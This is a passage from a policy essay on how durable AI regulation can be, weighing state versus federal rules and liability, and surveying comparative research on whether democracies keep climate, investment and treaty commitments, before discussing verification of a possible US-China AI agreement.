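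A federal override could remove all three at once. That risk is the main argument for making a federal law "a floor – not a ceiling", as Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Companies reply that differing state rules are expensive to follow. That objection has some force against Colorado's law, which affected thousands of ordinary businesses, but less against the frontier laws, because New York deliberately brought its law into line with California's.

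Even a federal law that overrides state rules could leave enforcement partly to the states. The July FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. A president could have told federal lawyers to drop these cases, but could not have ordered California's attorney general to do so.

Liability lets even more people enforce limits, because anyone harmed by an AI system can sue. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology says that liability for severe harm would put real consequences behind a developer's other duties, but that someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard.

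Lawsuits work poorly against the largest dangers. A court can order a company to pay damages only after harm has happened, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns. Legislators can also remove liability. In 2005, after American cities had sued gun makers over the cost of shootings, Congress shielded the industry from most such lawsuits.

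## Do democracies keep regulatory promises better than autocracies in other fields?

Few governments have binding rules for frontier AI, and most of those rules are less than three years old. Larger comparisons have to come from other fields, where researchers have decades of data on democracies and on autocracies, as they usually call countries whose rulers don't face competitive elections.

### Counting AI policies

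There is little statistical evidence on AI rules themselves. In *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy*, an undergraduate thesis at McMaster University, McIlvaney (2025) compared the number of AI policies in 69 countries with how democratic each country was. The policy counts came from a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the democracy scores from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate each country's political system. McIlvaney found no statistically significant link. More democratic countries seemed to have slightly fewer policies on guidance and regulation, but that could easily be chance.

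A sample of 69 countries is too small to rule out a modest link, because a simple correlation weaker than about 0.24 fails the usual test of significance. The main problem is that a count gives an ethics guideline the same weight as a law with heavy fines, and adding more countries wouldn't fix that. A count also can't show whether a government later enforced a rule or weakened it. A useful dataset would record each rule's penalties, whether it covers the developers of powerful models, and every later amendment.

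### Climate promises and emissions

Climate policy offers a better test because, like limiting AI companies, it requires governments to impose costs now to prevent harm later. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They scored each government's commitment from 0 to 1, based on whether and how quickly it ratified the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, whether it filed its latest climate report on time, and how often it paid its dues on time. They measured carbon dioxide emissions separately and controlled for differences in income, trade and exposure to climate change.

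More democratic countries made stronger climate commitments. Moving from China's level of political rights to Canada's raised the expected commitment score by 0.19. Democracies emitted slightly less per person than similar autocracies, but their emissions trend was not significantly better, and they did worse on an index relating emissions to national income. The gap between commitments and results was wider in democracies.

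The commitment score is a weak measure of whether a country made a demanding promise. China scored 0.65 and the United States 0.63, partly because China ratified the Kyoto Protocol and the United States did not. But the protocol set no emissions target for China, so ratifying it demanded little of China. The targets for rich countries applied from 2008, after the data end, so the study can't show which countries met them. It also compares different countries instead of following each country as it became more or less democratic.

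Bättig and Bernauer found a possible reason for the gap by looking at sectors separately. Transport emissions grew faster in more democratic countries, but emissions from electricity and heating showed no such pattern. They suggested that elected governments find it harder to restrict people's freedom to travel. The transport result is only weakly significant, but the same distinction may apply to AI. Voters were happy to block data centres, which, like power stations, they don't use directly, but they might be much less happy to lose a chatbot they use every day.

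Later research mostly supports this. *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus* (Lindvall and Karlsson, 2024) reviewed 72 articles and book chapters and concluded that democracies adopt more climate laws and policies, but that the evidence for lower emissions is weak. None of the studies suggested that autocracies perform better. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* (Shen, 2024) similarly argued that researchers have often been too optimistic about autocracies because they assume these governments have built-in advantages.

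If democracy itself produces climate policy, countries that become less democratic should produce less of it. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, tested this with data on 160 countries from 1991 to 2022. They identified periods when a country's V-Dem democracy score fell by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimated what would have happened without the fall. They found no significant effect on the number of climate policies or on emissions. However, they counted the policies governments adopted but not those they dismantled, so a government that passed three minor rules and gutted a major one would look more active. The study therefore doesn't show whether governments that become less democratic keep the climate policies they already have, which is the most important question for durability.

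### Which democracies keep costly policies?

Democracies differ greatly in how much their policies raise the price of fossil energy. In *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* (2019 working paper; political science journal version 2022), Finnegan measured how far taxes, subsidies and regulations in 18 rich democracies pushed the price of fossil energy above its world market price from 1995 to 2009. The average difference was $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark and $13 in France. It was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States, where policy made fossil energy cheaper than the world market price.

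Finnegan explains these differences partly by *electoral safety*, a government's chance of surviving an election after imposing costs on voters. Under proportional representation, a party that loses a few per cent of the vote loses only a few per cent of its seats, and coalition partners share the blame. In a winner-takes-all system, the same loss of votes can remove a government. The rest of the explanation is regular bargaining between the government, employers and unions, which lets ministers compensate an industry before it starts a public campaign. Countries with both had the strictest climate policies, which they achieved by charging households more than industry, by about $1,000 per tonne in Denmark.

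This is suggestive evidence from a small sample. The amount of bargaining changed over time in only nine of the 18 countries, and the link was about a third as strong when Finnegan compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries. The data include no autocracies. Policy that is strict in an average year also may not last.

Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), in *Institutions and Climate Change*, review studies that measure more directly how long policies last. In one, Finnegan and co-authors found that after the oil shocks of the 1970s, countries with proportional representation and strong welfare states kept their fuel taxes high, while countries with winner-takes-all elections cut theirs by 20% to 40% in real terms over the next decade. But proportional representation protected the taxes only where unions supported climate policy or stayed neutral. In another study,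 Germany kept renewable energy subsidies that cost consumers €7 billion a year, whereas Britain reversed its subsidies at a cost of about £1 billion.

The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has neither proportional representation nor regular bargaining of this kind. If Finnegan is right, American policy should swing sharply when power changes hands, as it did when Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule for AI developers. The argument is weaker for a rule whose costs fall on a few companies, because voters notice a higher petrol price much sooner than a developer's testing bill. Proportional representation doesn't guarantee that governments keep their promises, either. Most EU countries use it, and their governments still agreed to postpone part of the AI Act.

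Democracies also have independent courts that can make a government keep its promises. The Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by 25% by 2020, although the government met part of this target by buying credits from abroad. Campos and colleagues note that companies can use the same courts to challenge strict rules. In the United States, the side favouring stronger climate action won only 42% of decided climate cases, compared with 57% in countries with civil law systems such as Germany's. Those figures depend on which cases people choose to bring. AI companies can also challenge rules in court, as xAI did when it sued Colorado.

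### Promises to investors

Foreign investors care about broken promises because a factory is hard to move if the government later raises taxes or changes the rules. Jensen (2003), in *Democratic Governance and Multinational Corporations*, argued that democracies are more credible to investors because more people must agree before a policy changes and because voters can punish leaders who break their word.

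Jensen compared 114 countries, first relating their institutions in the 1980s to investment in the 1990s, then following changes from 1970 to 1997. Democracies attracted as much as 70% more foreign direct investment than autocracies relative to the size of their economies, after allowing for other differences. *Democracy and FDI* (2003), a German discussion paper, also reported more investment in democracies on average. This doesn't prove that companies invested more because they trusted democracies' promises, since they may prefer democracies for other reasons, such as better-educated workers.

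Quan Li and Adam Resnick reached a different conclusion in *Reversal of Fortunes* (2003), a study of developing countries. They found that democracies attract investment by protecting property better, but that democratic institutions reduce investment once that benefit is accounted for. They argued that elected governments limit multinational companies' monopoly power and give in to local firms that want protection from them. Choi (2009), in *The Effect of Outliers on Regression Analysis*, objected that a few unusual observations can change or reverse such results. Li (2009), in *Outlier, Measurement, and the Democracy-FDI Controversy*, replied that one of Choi's corrections left the findings much the same and that the other discarded 80 observations. The dispute is a reason to treat Jensen's 70% as an upper estimate.

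Even if Jensen is right, a promise to investors is different from a promise to protect the public, and the two can conflict. In 2011 Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early. It kept to that decision, but in 2021 it agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. AI investors may trust a democracy because they expect it not to impose limits. Li and Resnick's result applies to AI regulation at least as well as Jensen's, because it suggests that democracies are more willing to restrain powerful companies, even if some investors stay away.

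Democracies also break promises to investors at home. Despite elections and courts, American regulators can still reduce the profits they allow an electricity company after it has built a power station. In a study described by Campos and colleagues, Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu estimated that the companies would eventually have 59% more capital if regulators could commit in advance to the profits they would allow.

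### Democracy and growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, is the best-known evidence against the view that autocracies deliver growth more easily, which would leave them better able to bear the economic cost of limiting companies. It covers 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democracies after an economic crisis, so in a simple comparison the recovery could look like an effect of democracy. To avoid this, the economists allowed for each country's income in the preceding years and used waves of democratisation that spread through a region.

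Brookings' *Democracy is good for the economy. Can business defend it?* (2024) reports that becoming a democracy raised income per person by 20% to 25% over the next 25 years, or 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year. It attributes the gain to more investment, economic reform, better schooling and health care, and less social unrest.

How much democracy raises growth, and how soon, is open to dispute. Adam Przeworski and co-authors had earlier found no difference in growth between democracies and autocracies, as Jensen notes. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) repeats the later analysis but adds a measure of countries' relations with other powers. This shrinks the estimated effect of democracy most in the short and medium term, but a separate effect still emerges gradually. Part of the early boost may therefore come from new alliances. Errors in the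 data, however, may make the effect of democracy look smaller than it is. Luis Martínez compared official statistics with satellite images of lights at night and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

None of this evidence measures regulation, and many of the countries that became democracies in this period were much poorer than the United States or China. The evidence doesn't support the idea that autocracies can give up growth more easily. But an elected government may still fear a slump in the next 12 months, even if its economy does well over 25 years.

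### Promises to other countries

James Fearon explained in 1994 why a public threat by an elected leader might be unusually believable. In an international crisis, each government has reason to bluff because it wants the other to back down. But a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats may lose support at home, a loss Fearon called an *audience cost*. This cost grows as the crisis escalates, so a leader who is bluffing has reason to stop early, and one who continues shows a willingness to fight. Fearon suggested that audience costs are higher in democracies, which would make their leaders' threats more convincing. Other researchers have applied the same reasoning to treaties.

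There is some evidence that voters react this way. In Michael Tomz's 2007 survey experiment, Americans disapproved more of an imaginary president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected in 2011 that real leaders seldom make threats so clear that they can't back down, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Their objection applies strongly to AI, because a president who left an agreement with China could claim to be protecting American jobs, and many voters might approve.

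Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats also face audience costs, meaning punishment at home for backing down from a public threat. In a one-party state, for example, senior officials can remove a leader who humiliates the country. This makes the leader's threats more believable only if the officials can act together and foreign governments can see that they might. Weeks tested the argument on military disputes and found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in making threats believable. Leaders who personally controlled the army, the police and appointments were at a disadvantage, because nobody around them could safely punish them for backing down.

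When Weeks wrote, China's party leadership regularly replaced its top leader. Since then, China has abolished presidential term limits and Xi has gathered more personal power. On Weeks's reasoning, this makes Xi's promises less credible to foreigners, even if he intends to keep them. Trump also faces weaker audience costs than American presidents usually do, because he can't run again.

The evidence on treaties varies by subject. Bättig and Bernauer contrasted their climate results with earlier studies in which democracies complied better with agreements on human rights and monetary policy. Eric Neumayer found in 2005 that ratifying human rights treaties tended to improve human rights more in democracies, and often had no effect in very autocratic countries. But governments choose which treaties to join, so a good record of compliance may reflect caution about what they promise. The political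 scientist Jana von Stein, whom Bättig and Bernauer quote, suggests that democracies keep their word largely because "they only make promises they know they can keep".

Military alliances are a harder test, because keeping the promise can mean going to war. Brett Ashley Leeds studied alliances from 1816 to 1944 and found that democracies were less likely to violate them. Great powers were more likely to violate them, which is discouraging for any agreement between the United States and China. In 2004, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found instead that democracies were less reliable allies, and thought that changes of government were one reason.

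### How closely do these fields resemble AI?

| Field | Speed of change | Concentration | Visibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Climate** | Slow, since a power station can run for 40 years | Millions of polluters, including drivers | Emissions are measurable, but most damage comes later |
| **Foreign investment** | Moderate | Thousands of companies in every industry | An investor soon notices a higher tax or a seizure |
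| **Arms control** | Moderate | A few governments and their suppliers | Missiles are visible, but laboratories can hide weapons research |
| **Frontier AI** | Very fast | Perhaps a dozen developers | Some failures are public, but others appear only in private tests |

Like AI regulation, climate policy has benefits that are widely spread and slow to arrive. But it is a poor guide to how quickly governments can regulate AI, because a rule about AI models may need changes every year, while a fuel tax still works after ten years without amendment.

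Officials can inspect a dozen AI developers far more easily than they can check every car, but with so few companies, each one's lobbying or departure matters more. Foreign investment is the least useful comparison because it mainly measures whether governments keep promises to companies. Arms control is the closest comparison for an international AI agreement, because in both cases a few powerful actors have strong reasons to cheat and can hide some of what they do.

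### An AI agreement between the United States and China

An American president can make an international agreement quickly without the Senate, but the next president can leave it just as quickly. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016 and has since left it twice. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, which is very difficult to get, and a president can still withdraw from it later. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range missiles. Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

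Congress could strengthen an AI agreement by writing its limits into American law, where they would stay in force even if a president left the agreement. It could also forbid the president to leave without its consent, as it did for NATO in 2023, though no court has tested that law. In China, the legislature's Standing Committee ratifies treaties, but it doesn't reject what the party leadership has signed. Washington can therefore infer much less about future policy from the committee's vote than Beijing can from a Senate vote.

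A change of government is more likely to undo the American side of the bargain than the Chinese side. Chinese officials know that the next president may oppose whatever Trump signs. China's leadership is more stable, but Xi could change policy without an election, a parliamentary debate or a public explanation.

Elections can also distort the original promise. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith, 2025) presents a formal model of climate pledges with two parties, one of which finds it less costly to cut emissions. The governing party makes a pledge, voters choose the next government, and other countries later shame that government if it seems to have missed the target. A party that wants large cuts can set a high target to bind its successor. A party that opposes cuts may also set a high target, because it expects to ignore it, while its rival would feel obliged to meet it and would therefore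 look expensive to voters. A president friendly to AI companies could likewise sign a strict agreement and leave the opposition to defend its costs. The model is not based on data, and it assumes that voters foresee what each party will do.

The model also helps explain why verification matters. The chance that other countries shame a government is

Φ(√β × (y − a)),

where y is the pledge, a is what the government does, β is the precision of monitoring, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose, in invented units, that a government misses its pledge by 0.1. With poor monitoring (β = 1), the chance of being shamed is 54%, barely more than the 50% it would face if it had met the pledge exactly. With precise monitoring (β = 100), the chance is 84%. A government gains little from honesty if nobody can tell the difference.

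The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s, but was able to run a huge weapons programme in secret because the treaty provided no inspections. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, but three years later American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. Outside monitoring worked better for a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Scientists at stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of a rise in emissions after 2012 to eastern China, Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

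Satellites can find large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips inside them, but it would be much harder to prove that a developer had not copied a model, improved its training method or used a dangerous system internally. China would also find it easier to learn about American violations than the United States would to learn about Chinese ones, because American journalists, employees and lawsuits expose secrets. The United States would therefore need stronger inspection rights, while China would want more protection against a sudden American exit from an agreement.

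Those demands are hard to satisfy together. Inspectors who can check what a model does may also learn how to build it, so each side would worry about losing its secrets. A long notice period would make withdrawal less sudden, but it would also bind a government to the limits for months after it discovered that the other side had cheated. The missile treaty required six months' notice, which is enough time for an AI developer to train and release a new model.
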